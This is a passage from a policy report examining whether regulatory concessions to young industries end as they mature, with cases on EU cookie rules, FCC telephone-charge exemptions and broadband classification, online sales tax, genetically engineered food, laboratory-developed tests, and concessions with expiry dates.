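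The EU has had more trouble regulating browsers. In 2017 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that browsers offer privacy settings covering third-party cookies, but it gave up on the bill in 2025 after years without agreement. It tried again in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package that also included a delay to some of the EU's AI rules. One article would have made websites honour choices that users had set in their browsers. The Council, which represents the member states, removed that article from its draft in June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and names Germany and Google as defenders of cookie banners. In September, nineteen digital rights groups asked for the article to be restored,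 calling it the only real simplification in the package (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*).

They did not succeed with the Council. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that the Council's negotiating position of October 21, 2026 keeps consent for most cookies but exempts six uses, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page on the screen. A site that a user has refused would have to wait four months before asking again, not the six months the Commission proposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the Council's text places no duty on browsers. None of this is law yet, and Parliament is not expected to settle its own position until February 2027, a month after California's browser rule takes effect.

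## Exemptions for online services from telephone charges and sales tax

Web users who object to tracking are hard to organise. The exemptions from telephone charges and sales tax, however, cost telephone companies, shops and state governments money, and all of these employ lobbyists. By Coate and Morris's reasoning, these exemptions should have been easier to end. Yet the telephone exemption lasted until hardly anybody needed it, and the sales tax exemption lasted half a century.

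### Telephone lines and the computers attached to them

In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, began considering whether to also regulate companies whose customers used a distant computer over a telephone line. By 1971 it had decided not to. Oxman (1999), in the FCC staff paper *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, explains that the commission saw "no natural or economic barriers to free entry" into data processing, so it did not think data companies needed the supervision that telephone monopolies did. That reasoning would apply equally to an old industry. The commission worried more about telephone companies, which might subsidise their own data businesses from telephone bills or give rivals worse lines, so it made them run such businesses through separate affiliates.

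In 1980 the FCC formally distinguished basic services, which only transmit information, from enhanced services, which use a computer to change the information, add to it, or let the customer interact with stored information. When someone calls a voicemail system, for example, the call is a basic service and the voicemail is an enhanced one. Only basic services had to follow the rules for common carriers, which must serve everybody on reasonable terms. Congress adopted nearly the same distinction in 1996, under the names "telecommunications service" and "information service".

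### A temporary exemption from per-minute charges

Regulators also let data companies pay less than long-distance carriers for local telephone lines. When AT&T carried a call from Ohio to Texas, it used the local companies' lines at both ends and paid each company by the minute. Regulators set these access charges above cost to keep local telephone service cheap. A customer of CompuServe, an early online service, might dial a local number to reach a computer in another state. The call used the same kind of local line, but CompuServe paid only the monthly rate for an ordinary business line.

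The FCC had meant to charge both kinds of company, but on reconsideration it excused enhanced services (FCC, 1983) because paying the full charges at once would bring huge cost increases "which could affect their viability". Some customers' charges might have risen as much as tenfold, which the commission called rate shock. There was also no practical way to tell which calls on these lines were interstate. The commission described the exemption as part of a transition, after which everybody would pay on the same basis, but it set no end date.

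Companies that bought long-distance service in bulk and resold it received a similar exemption for the same reason. The FCC ended theirs in 1986, which shows that it could withdraw a temporary exemption when it wanted to. The resellers' exemption was probably harder to defend because they sold ordinary telephone calls in competition with carriers that paid the charges.

### The "modem tax"

In June 1987 the FCC proposed to end the exemption for enhanced services too, from January 1, 1988. Levitan (1987), in *Telecomputing Today*, complained that the FCC had dropped the same idea under public pressure in another inquiry only two months earlier. The commission argued that rate shock could justify a temporary exemption but not a permanent one, and that other callers were paying more than their share of the cost of local lines.

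Telenet, a data network that would have had to pay, calculated the cost in an analysis that Petersen (1987) posted in *Pc Pursuit kit for replying to FCC modem fees docket*. The average charge for carrying the call was 3.12 cents a minute, and the contribution to the cost of local service was another 4.33 cents, for a total of 7.45 cents a minute, or $4.47 an hour. Telenet had an interest in a high figure, but the FCC's own estimate, according to Levitan, was up to $4.50.

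CompuServe's standard evening price was then $6 an hour for the slowest connection and $12.50 for a faster one, according to COMPUTE! (1987). If CompuServe had passed on the whole charge, a customer who spent ten hours a month online would have paid $104.70 instead of $60 at the slow speed, or $169.70 instead of $125 at the faster one. Telenet sold some evening access for less than $1 an hour, and those prices would have risen more than fivefold.

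Telenet gave its customers model letters, the names of all 100 senators and advice on when to call FCC commissioners. The FCC received about 10,000 letters, more than on any earlier telephone issue, according to a March 1988 Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *Modem-user Tax* (BMACLENN, 1991). Edward Markey, chairman of the House telecommunications subcommittee, prepared a bill to block the charge. Congress was already angry with the FCC over an unrelated broadcasting decision, and an official described dropping the plan as a tactical move to placate Congress and computer users.

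The FCC formally explained its decision differently in *In the Matter of Amendments of Part 69* (1988). Data companies had told it that their industry was fragile and at an "infant" stage, but it put more weight on two changes already under way: local telephone companies were about to offer some information services themselves and to open their networks to competitors on new terms. It called this an unusually volatile period and closed the proceeding, adding that it could return to the question at "some appropriate future date". It also warned data companies that they now had "actual notice" that the exemption was not permanent.

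Many telephone companies, state regulators and consumer groups had supported the charge, but few wanted it immediately, and one regional telephone company, NYNEX, asked the FCC to wait. *The Modem Tax* (Smith, 2023) quotes an FCC spokeswoman as saying that "there wasn't enough support from the phone companies". Telenet's analysis suggests that support was weak because the local companies had very little to gain. They shared a pool of subsidy money whose size would not have changed, so most of the benefit would have gone to long-distance callers. Telenet estimated that long-distance prices might fall by half of one percent at most, while data customers would have paid several dollars more an hour.

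### Reasons that changed after the industry grew

*A Hoax In Time* (Meeks, 1994) quotes an adviser to Reed Hundt, then the FCC's chairman, as saying that the agency might consider charging online services "some years down the road", but only after it had reformed the charges. Telephone companies did not want to wait that long. By 1996, internet providers were selling unlimited access for a monthly fee, and customers left their lines connected for hours. Bell Atlantic's chief lawyer told the Associated Press that "the internet is not destitute". According to Smith, Pacific Bell estimated that the extra congestion would cost it $100 million in 1997, and proposed charging one cent a minute for internet access. For someone online an hour a day, that comes to about $18 a month, nearly as much as a typical unlimited account cost.

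Netscape, Apple and America Online formed a coalition to defend the exemption, and the FCC (1997) kept it. The FCC continued to describe the industry as "still-evolving", and thought the internet might have grown more slowly if providers had paid the charges since 1983. Most of its other reasons were unrelated to the industry's age. The charges were above cost and badly structured, so the FCC saw no sense in extending them to more companies. Internet providers already paid for their lines, and telephone companies earned money from households that ordered a second line for a modem. Better equipment could relieve the congestion.

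The commission also doubted that internet providers used the network as long-distance companies did. Oxman gives this as a reason for the original exemption, but in 1983 the FCC had grouped enhanced services with carriers and resellers as relatively heavy interstate users of local lines. The newer argument may be right, since an internet connection differs from a voice call. An exemption based on the danger of rate shock should end when companies can afford to pay. The newer argument made the industry's growth irrelevant, because it allowed the exemption to last as long as the charge was flawed.

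Because calls to internet providers were treated as local, local telephone companies paid each other for completing them. Internet providers receive many calls but make few, so new telephone companies signed them up and collected payments from the established ones. In *Common carrier services* (1999), the FCC explained that it was still treating these calls "as though" they were local. In *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2001), it reaffirmed that they were mainly interstate and capped the payments. The cap gave the established companies relief from a cost the exemption had helped to create, and internet providers kept the exemption.

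The exemption never formally ended. In November 2011 the FCC decided to phase out, over six to nine years, most of the charges that carriers paid for delivering calls to local customers. By then most households had broadband, which does not tie up a telephone line, so few connections still needed the exemption. The phase-out largely provided the equal treatment that the FCC had promised in 1983, by removing charges from long-distance companies. This was close to a lesson Oxman had drawn in 1999, that when internet services replace older ones, regulators should "begin to deregulate the old instead of regulate the new".

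### Why internet telephony lost its exemption quickly

Companies that sold telephone calls over the internet had a much shorter period of freedom. In April 1999 the telephone company US West asked the FCC to rule that these companies owed access charges, Oxman reports. In 2004 the FCC ruled that AT&T owed them for one service, which used the internet only in the middle of an otherwise ordinary call. Vonage, the best-known newcomer, began selling phone service over customers' broadband connections in 2002. In November 2004 the FCC stopped Minnesota from regulating it as a telephone company.

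Within two years the commission had imposed three of a telephone company's main duties on services that could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. In May 2005 it gave these services until late November to start sending emergency calls, along with the caller's location, to the right local centre. In August 2005 it required them to prepare their systems for court-ordered wiretaps by May 2007. In June 2006 it made them pay into the universal-service fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries.

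Internet telephone services such as Vonage replaced the household telephone, so people expected them to work like one. Early in 2005, a teenager in Houston could not reach emergency services through her family's Vonage telephone after intruders shot her parents. Texas sued Vonage the next month. By contrast, when CompuServe avoided an access charge, the cost was spread across millions of long-distance bills, where it was hard to notice.

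The internet telephone companies' opponents also had more at stake than the telephone companies had in 1987. The FBI and the Justice Department had asked for the wiretap rule because criminals could otherwise avoid surveillance by changing telephone companies. Each customer who switched to an internet telephone reduced the revenue that supported the universal-service fund, on which many rural telephone companies depended. The internet telephone companies had only a few million customers and a few years of investment to defend.

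The FCC could impose duties on internet telephony one at a time. It never settled whether the service was a telecommunications service or an information service, and it left Vonage free of many state rules on prices and licensing. If the commission had had to choose between full telephone regulation and none, it might well have waited longer to act. The data companies of 1987 faced a single charge that would have raised some prices by half or more. That left less room for compromise, although the FCC could have phased the charge in.

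### Broadband and the old distinction

The 1980 distinction became more valuable when the companies that owned the wires began to sell internet access themselves. Oxman records that the FCC classed telephone companies' high-speed transmission as a telecommunications service in 1998, but early in 1999 declined to regulate cable internet, which he called a "nascent market". In 2002 the commission classified cable internet as an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2005. Telephone companies complained that they faced heavier rules than their cable rivals, and later in 2005 the FCC began to regulate them just as lightly.

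The classification has since changed with control of the White House. Under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 so that it could bar providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency reversed that decision under Trump in 2017, then restored the 2015 classification under Biden in April 2024. Appeals courts upheld the first two decisions because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

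The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, interpreted the statute without deferring to the FCC, held that broadband is an information service and struck down the 2024 order. Supporters of the order decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Previously, three of the FCC's five commissioners could vote to end the concession by reclassifying broadband. That will now be very hard unless Congress changes the law, so the concession is about as secure as one that Congress wrote itself.

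In 1980 the distinction protected small data companies that depended on a telephone monopoly, but it now protects the country's largest cable and telephone companies. Their defenders argue that utility-style rules discourage investment in networks, and rarely that the companies are fragile. The investment argument applies to any industry with expensive equipment.

Telephone customers pay more into the universal-service fund because broadband is exempt. The fund's income comes from charges on interstate and international telephone revenue, including internet telephony, which telephone companies usually pass on as a line on the bill. As customers made fewer paid calls, that revenue shrank and the rate rose, from under 6 percent in 2000 to 38.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the fund in June 2025 against a claim that Congress had given away its taxing power. In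 early 2026 the rate was still more than a third and broadband revenue remained exempt. Members of both parties in Congress had been discussing whether broadband providers or large online companies should contribute. Reclassifying broadband would not be enough to bring its customers into the fund, since the FCC's 2015 order reclassified it and still left them out.

### A sales-tax rule made for mail order

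Online shops benefited from a sales tax exemption that originated in constitutional doctrine about mail-order catalogues. Its supporters only later defended it as help for online commerce. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access but did not create this exemption.

A shop adds sales tax to the price and sends it to the state. If a resident buys from a seller in another state that does not collect the tax, the resident owes the same amount directly, but few people pay. In 1967 Illinois tried to make National Bellas Hess collect the tax from its Illinois customers, although the mail-order company was in Missouri and had no shops, staff or property in Illinois. The Supreme Court ruled that a state could not require this of a seller whose only contact with its residents was by post or common carrier. The Court feared that sellers would otherwise have to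 follow the varying rates and exemptions of many local governments.

North Dakota challenged the rule in a case against Quill, a mail-order seller of office supplies. The state's highest court observed that mail order had grown from a minor business in 1967 to one with annual sales of $183.3 billion in 1989. In 1992 the Supreme Court accepted that it might have decided differently if the question were new, but it kept the physical-presence requirement, partly because companies had relied on it. The Court also thought the exemption had probably contributed to mail order's growth. Investment made under the concession had become a reason to keep it, much as in Coate and Morris's model, though the companies were persuading judges instead of paying politicians. The Court added that Congress could change the rule.

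The exemption then applied to far more sales as shopping moved to the web. Wayfair, an online furniture company, told shoppers that one of the best things about buying from it was that it did not have to charge sales tax. South Dakota's state rate was 4.5 percent, so a buyer there saved $45 on a $1,000 sofa. A local furniture shop had to charge the tax, so it could match Wayfair's total price only by accepting a lower margin.

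Shops and state governments asked Congress for help. In May 2013 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to let states require large out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax, but the House never voted on the bill. Some members thought it would burden small online businesses, and others saw it as a tax increase. South Dakota, which depends heavily on sales tax because it has no income tax, went back to the courts. Justice Anthony Kennedy had invited a challenge to the Quill decision in a 2015 opinion, and the next year the state passed a law that openly contradicted Quill. The law covered sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or at least 200 separate transactions in the state each year.

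The Supreme Court upheld this approach in South Dakota v. Wayfair in June 2018, by five votes to four. Kennedy's majority opinion cited estimates that the old rule cost the states between $8 billion and $33 billion a year. The lower end is probably more accurate, because it matches work by the Government Accountability Office from 2017, when many large online sellers already collected the tax. Kennedy wrote that physical presence was a poor test of whether a company did business in a state, since a seller with one small warehouse in a state had to collect the tax on everything it sold there, while a much larger seller with only a website did not. The rule also gave companies a reason to avoid opening useful shops or warehouses. He called the rule a "judicially created tax shelter" and thought software could make it easier to collect tax in many places.

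All four dissenters agreed that the original 1967 decision was wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that online commerce had become an important part of the economy under the existing rule, and that Congress was better placed to weigh the disruption of changing it. He worried about small sellers facing more than 10,000 tax jurisdictions, some of which taxed one kind of snack but not another. He also noted that states were already collecting most of the tax they were owed. Roberts saw the industry's growth under a concession as a reason to be careful about ending it, while Mill would have taken it as evidence that the industry could manage without help.

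By 2023 every state with a general sales tax required large remote sellers to collect it. The states generally exempt sellers below a threshold, so a small newcomer can still grow for a while before it has to collect the tax.

### What organised opponents could win

Amazon's history suggests that investment does not always make a concession harder to end. At first, Amazon chose locations partly to avoid collecting sales tax. To deliver faster, it later built warehouses near its customers, which gave it a physical presence in more and more states. By 2013 it supported the Senate bill, and from April 2017 it collected the tax on its own sales in every state that had one. The warehouses had made the exemption worth less to Amazon and more to its smaller competitors. The companies left to defend the rule in 2018 were much weaker than the industry as a whole.

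Rival carriers and rival shops also had different ways to end the unequal treatment. A telephone company that resents a competitor's exemption can ask regulators to lift the rule from everybody, as telephone companies did over broadband in 2005. It may prefer this to having the rule extended to the competitor. Shops cannot expect the same relief, because general sales taxes supply close to a third of state governments' tax revenue. Their only realistic demand was that online sellers should pay too. The states wanted the same thing, and they had their own lawyers and could write a law to provoke a test case, but it still took 26 years after Quill to win.

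## Light rules for genetically engineered products and laboratory tests

A light safety rule for a new food or medical test exposes people to a risk that nobody can measure well at the start, whereas economists could estimate how much money the exemptions for online services cost other people. If the risk turns out to be small, the rule can reasonably stay light after the industry has grown rich. Genetically engineered crops in the United States are probably the best example of a concession that lasted for this reason. Laboratory-developed medical tests were also lightly regulated at first, but when the regulator decided that the risk had grown, a court ruled that the regulator had no power to act.

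### Research rules that loosened as evidence came in

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Soon after the first experiments, reported in 1972, some scientists began to worry that a harmless bacterium carrying a foreign gene might cause disease. In 1974 a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines in June 1976.

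The guidelines banned some experiments and set a level of containment for each of the others. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of laboratory, from P1, which every hospital already had, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

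In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the strain of E. coli used in most of this research, was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous. It still took NIH until December 1978 to revise the guidelines. (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that a mock telegram from the Vatican celebrated the end of the struggle with the words "Habemus regimen recombinatum".)

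The new version of the guidelines lowered containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. It also let anyone propose further changes, which a committee that included non-scientists discussed in public before NIH decided. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) records that NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain in January 1980 and exempted research with the strain in July 1981. About 80 percent of studies used K-12, so most of the research was now exempt. Two scientists proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

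NIH began with strict guidelines for recombinant DNA research, paid for experiments to measure the risk, and set up a regular process for acting on the results. Private companies were exempt from the start because the guidelines covered only federally funded research, but most chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, none of which reached the floor of either house. Congress never withdrew the companies' exemption, which mattered less each year as NIH relaxed the guidelines.

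The exemption may well outlast the guidelines. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them, which would still bind only institutions that receive NIH support. The new policy would cover natural agents that cause human disease as well as engineered ones, and would drop engineered plants (NIH, 2026).

### A framework without a new law

By the early 1980s companies wanted to sell engineered organisms, which several agencies had some claim to regulate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reports that the young industry, which faced foreign competition and high research costs, warned Washington that it was sinking into "regulatory quicksand". In 1984 the White House set up a working group, whose conclusions became the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986).

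The group decided that existing laws were adequate for most products, so each product would fall under the law that already governed its use. The Department of Agriculture would handle risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would handle pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food and medicines. The principle was to regulate a product based on its characteristics, regardless of how it was made.

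The framework uses the infant-industry argument for a safety rule more plainly than official documents usually do. The group had wanted to protect health and the environment with enough flexibility to "avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". White House spokesman Speakes announced the framework in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Coordinated Framework*. He spoke of making American companies more competitive abroad and promised that the controls would be "frequently monitored and improved".

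But the group also argued that the new techniques extended older ones and could produce similar or identical products. If so, an engineered tomato needs no special rule, however large the company that sells it. Unlike the infant-industry argument, this one still applies after the industry matures, as long as the evidence supports it.

In practice, the Agriculture Department did consider how a plant was made. Its powers concerned plant pests, so it mainly reviewed engineered plants that contained genetic material from a pest. Many early ones did, because developers used a tumour-causing soil bacterium to carry new genes into plants. In 2011 the department told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that it had no authority to regulate the company's herbicide-tolerant bluegrass, because Scotts had used no pest DNA and had fired the gene into the plant's cells rather than using the bacterium. A conventionally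 bred grass with the same trait would have needed no review either. The department's rule was therefore an extra burden on most engineered crops compared with conventional ones, and the concession to the industry lay in the rules for food.

### The 1992 policy on food

American law requires FDA approval for a new food additive, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. An inserted gene adds DNA and usually a new protein to a food. In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would presume that engineered foods were generally recognised as safe, so companies did not have to submit them for review before sale (Open Casebook, *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy*). A company would need approval only if the added substance differed significantly from those already in food.

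The FDA instead invites developers to consult it. A company sends a summary of its own safety tests, and FDA scientists ask questions until they have no more. The agency then sends a letter, noting the company's conclusion that the food is safe and reminding the company that it remains responsible for safety.

People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a concession. Engineered tomatoes were treated no more lightly than conventional ones, since plant breeders have never needed the FDA's permission to sell a new tomato. But they were treated much more lightly than a new sweetener, whose maker may have to prove its safety to the FDA before selling it.

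The FDA defended the policy on scientific grounds, saying it knew of no information showing that engineered foods differed from others in any meaningful or uniform way. Vice President Dan Quayle, who presented the policy as deregulation, talked about the industry's growth and America's lead in it. Neither relied much on the argument that the industry was fragile. Documents from a lawsuit later showed that some FDA scientists had objected that genetic engineering carried different risks from ordinary breeding. In 2000 a federal court deferred to the agency and upheld the policy, which counts as a review and a renewal.

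### A notice rule and a labelling law

The FDA reopened the policy in January 2001, a few months after taco shells turned out to contain StarLink, an engineered maize that the EPA had approved only for animal feed. The agency proposed that companies notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food and supply evidence that the food was as safe as its conventional counterpart (FDA press release, 2001). BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001) pointed out that this would formalise the voluntary system without requiring approval.

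The FDA never finalised the rule. The supermarket trade association FMI (2001) noted in its comments that the agency believed every engineered food on the market had already been through a consultation. The rule would therefore have cost established companies little, but it also seemed less urgent. Critics who wanted compulsory approval had little reason to fight for it. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, called the process "watered down consumer protection".

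Congress passed a labeling law in 2016, just after Vermont had begun to require labels. The federal law requires food companies to disclose genetically engineered ingredients, but lets them use a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It also overrode Vermont's stricter law. Food companies had long opposed compulsory labels, but they preferred one national rule to a different one in each state. Disclosure became compulsory in 2022, and in October 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Agriculture Department had been wrong to exempt highly refined foods in which tests could no longer detect the altered DNA. The law did not narrow the 1992 policy, because it covers disclosure of how food is made and leaves the safety rules unchanged.

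In February 2024 the FDA reaffirmed voluntary consultation in new guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). By then the industry was well established, with more than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton on American farms genetically engineered.

### Whether the light rule held up

The policy's defenders can point to decades of people eating the food. In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed some 900 studies of engineered crops and found no substantiated evidence that foods from them were less safe than other foods. They also compared health trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people mostly had not, and found no differences in patterns of cancer, obesity, kidney disease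 or food allergies that suggested the food was harmful. The record on farms was worse, because farmers had relied so heavily on one herbicide that many weeds became resistant to it.

Critics reply that much of the safety data comes from the companies that sell the seeds. In a voluntary consultation, the company chooses the tests, pays for them and writes the summary. Krimsky and Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the twenty members of the National Academies' committee had financial conflicts of interest that its report did not disclose.

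Companies' tests sometimes reveal problems with their own products. In 1996 Nordlee and colleagues found that a soybean engineered with a Brazil nut gene carried the nut's main allergen. Pioneer, the seed company developing the soybean, had helped pay for the work and dropped the product. Public money has also paid for independent tests. In an EU-funded project, Steinberg and colleagues fed rats an engineered maize for up to two years and reported in 2019 that they had found no harm. A French team had claimed in 2012 that the same maize caused tumours, in a paper the journal later retracted.

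National health statistics can miss a harm that affects thousands of people. Suppose a new protein in food caused an allergy in one person in 10,000. That would affect about 34,000 Americans, but it would raise the share of people with a food allergy, now about 6 percent, by only a hundredth of a percentage point. An increase that small would not be noticed in a comparison between countries. Tests before sale have to catch a problem of this size, so it matters who runs them and whether a company can skip them.

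The evidence therefore supports the presumption of safety more strongly than it supports voluntary consultation. The 2001 proposal would have kept the rules light while guarding against any company that skipped the consultation.

### Gene editing reopens the plant rules

The European Union, by contrast, has strict rules. A 1990 law and a stricter one from 2001 require a risk assessment and official approval before anyone may plant or sell an engineered organism there, and engineered food must carry a label. The EU approved no new engineered crops between late 1998 and 2004. Since then, its farmers have grown only one engineered crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe's strict rules have lasted about as long as America's light ones, as one would expect from Freitas-Groff's results on narrowly decided laws. The rules differ even though European and American scientists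 had access to the same studies.

Gene editing then put pressure on both regimes. It changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place and need not add anything from another species, so breeders may have been able to produce the same plant by older methods. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants still counted as genetically modified. The European Commission proposed changing the rules in July 2023, but member states and the European Parliament did not agree on a change until 2026.

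*EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the new law took effect on July 16, 2026, but most of it will not apply until July 2028. The European Commission's *New genomic techniques* explains that edited plants similar to conventional ones will face the same rules as conventional plants once the authorities have verified their status. Plants with more complex changes and plants edited to tolerate herbicides stay under the old law.

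The Commission points to scientific advances since 2001, but economic worries mattered too. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), the member states wanted a more competitive farm sector that depended less on the rest of the world. Europe had few companies of its own in the field because of its strict rule, and supporters of the change could now cite that as a reason to relax the rule.

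American officials had tried to make a similar change without a new law. The Agriculture Department withdrew a first proposal in 2017 and replaced it with one that the industry liked better. The final rule of May 2020 was the first full revision since 1987, according to *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)*, a page from APHIS, the branch of the department that reviews plants. It exempted plants that conventional breeders could have produced and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. The Congressional Research Service quotes a consumer group's complaint that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight". A trade association for grain and feed companies also objected, because foreign buyers might refuse crops that regulators had not reviewed.

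On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck the rule down. It found that the department had not dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. But the court left earlier decisions in place, partly because the department had already exempted at least 99 plants. Developers who used the exemption before the ruling have kept it, while later developers must use the older process.

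The department went back to its earlier rules and began writing new exemptions. In June 2026 it sent an interim rule to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). Among other things, the department planned to exempt plants that the EPA already regulates. In October it was still clearing plants one by one, including a marigold engineered to produce red flowers (Bergeson, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*, 2026).

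The court objected to how the department justified the 2020 rule, so the department can try again with better reasons. The FDA, however, lost a case over laboratory tests for a reason it cannot fix by itself.

### Laboratory-developed tests

Most medical tests sold to laboratories as kits count as medical devices, and the riskier ones need the FDA's permission before sale. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory makes and uses. In 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices, these tests were few and mostly simple, and hospitals typically ran them for their own patients. The FDA came to regard them as devices too, but generally chose not to apply its rules to them.

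The industry no longer fits that description. Laboratories now test samples from doctors all over the country, and some of their genetic tests help doctors choose which drug to give a cancer patient. When the FDA finally wrote a rule, it estimated that about 1,200 laboratories were offering some 80,000 such tests.

There was evidence both for and against tightening the rules. Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal, had offered nearly all of its unreliable tests without FDA review. But in February 2020 the FDA required laboratories to obtain emergency authorisation for their own COVID-19 tests, and some laboratories that were ready to test patients lost weeks in the first month of the American outbreak.

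The FDA announced in 2010 that it meant to regulate these tests and published a draft plan in 2014, but it shelved the plan after the 2016 election. A bill to create a separate system for them failed in Congress in 2022. On May 6, 2024, the agency issued a final rule that would have ended its leniency over four years (Gonzalez, 2025, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*).

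Even under this rule, the FDA said it would generally not require approval for tests already on sale, partly because patients and doctors relied on them. After nearly fifty years of light rules, the stricter requirements would therefore have applied mainly to new tests. This might also have protected established laboratories from competition, because newcomers would have had to pay for approvals that their older rivals had avoided.

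Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule, about five weeks before its first stage was due to begin. Congress had passed a separate law on clinical laboratories in 1988 and put the agency that runs Medicare in charge of it. The judge concluded that the FDA's power over devices did not cover these tests, according to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025). The FDA did not appeal and restored the old wording of its regulations in September 2025, so the episode counts only as a review.

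Delay probably weakened the FDA's case. If the agency had written the rule before 1988, nobody could have cited the laboratory law against it. The judge might also have accepted the FDA's reading of its own powers if the case had arisen before the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) counts this among the first challenges to an FDA rule decided after that change. The FDA could still have lost, since the judge also thought the wording of the device law did not fit a service that a laboratory performs.

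Decades of leniency also let the laboratories argue that the FDA had never made a concession, because it had no authority over their tests in the first place. Gonzalez, whose firm represented some of the laboratories, accordingly writes of the FDA's "purported policy" of enforcement discretion. The FDA had believed it could end the arrangement whenever the tests became risky enough. To do so now, it would probably need a new law from Congress, and the laboratories that would lobby against one are far larger than those of 1976.

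## Concessions written with an expiry date

The FDA could put off its decision on laboratory tests for decades because it had no deadline. Lawmakers gave five other concessions an expiry date, so supporters would have to win a new decision or lose the concession. If concessions last mainly because people stop paying attention, most of these should have ended or shrunk once their industries grew. Only one has ended, in March 2026, and nearly all the governments involved wanted to extend it.

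| Concession | Reason first given | First term | Renewals | Lapses | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability for nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson Act, 1957) | Companies would not build reactors without it | 10 years | 6: 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003, 2005, 2024 | 3, for new reactors only | Runs to the end of 2065 |
| Federal cover for large launch accidents (1988) | To help a commercial launch industry emerge | 5 years | 9: 1992, 1999, 2000, 2004, 2009, 2013, 2014, 2015, 2024 | 2, each under three weeks | Runs to September 2028 |
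| Bar on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight (2004) | To give a new industry time to develop | 8 years | At least 7: 2012, 2015, 2023 (twice), 2024 (three times) | None found | Runs to January 1, 2028 |
| Ban on new taxes on internet access (1998) | To keep new taxes from holding back the internet | 3 years | 9: 2001, 2004, 2007, five short ones in 2014 and 2015, 2016 | 2, of about 5 weeks and 13 months | Permanent |
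| Moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions (1998) | To encourage early digital trade | About 18 months | 11: 2001, 2004, 2005, 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 | 3 | Lapsed in March 2026 |

That makes at least 42 renewals and ten lapses. By this report's definitions, each lapse is a withdrawal, but governments reversed nine of the ten, taking almost two years in the slowest case.

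Serious decisions were rarer than the number of renewals suggests. About a quarter of the extensions lasted less than a year, and Congress put many of these into bills that kept the government or the Federal Aviation Administration running. For the tax ban, Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) counts eight extensions before the permanent one, while the annotated text in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) lists only five amending laws in all. The five concessions are also well known, so others that expired quietly may be missing.

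Coate and Morris's model implies that even a short gap could end a concession permanently. None of the nine reversed lapses had this effect, probably because they gave firms little reason to adapt to the ordinary rule. Reactors already licensed kept their liability cap, and launch companies kept the cover on existing licences. When Congress renewed the tax ban in December 2004, it backdated the ban to the day it had lapsed.

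### How reactor owners insure each other

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024) records the argument that commercial nuclear power would need limits on the liability of utilities and reactor suppliers. The Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million, and the government promised to pay the $500 million above the insurers' share. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, which seemed long enough for insurers to gain experience.

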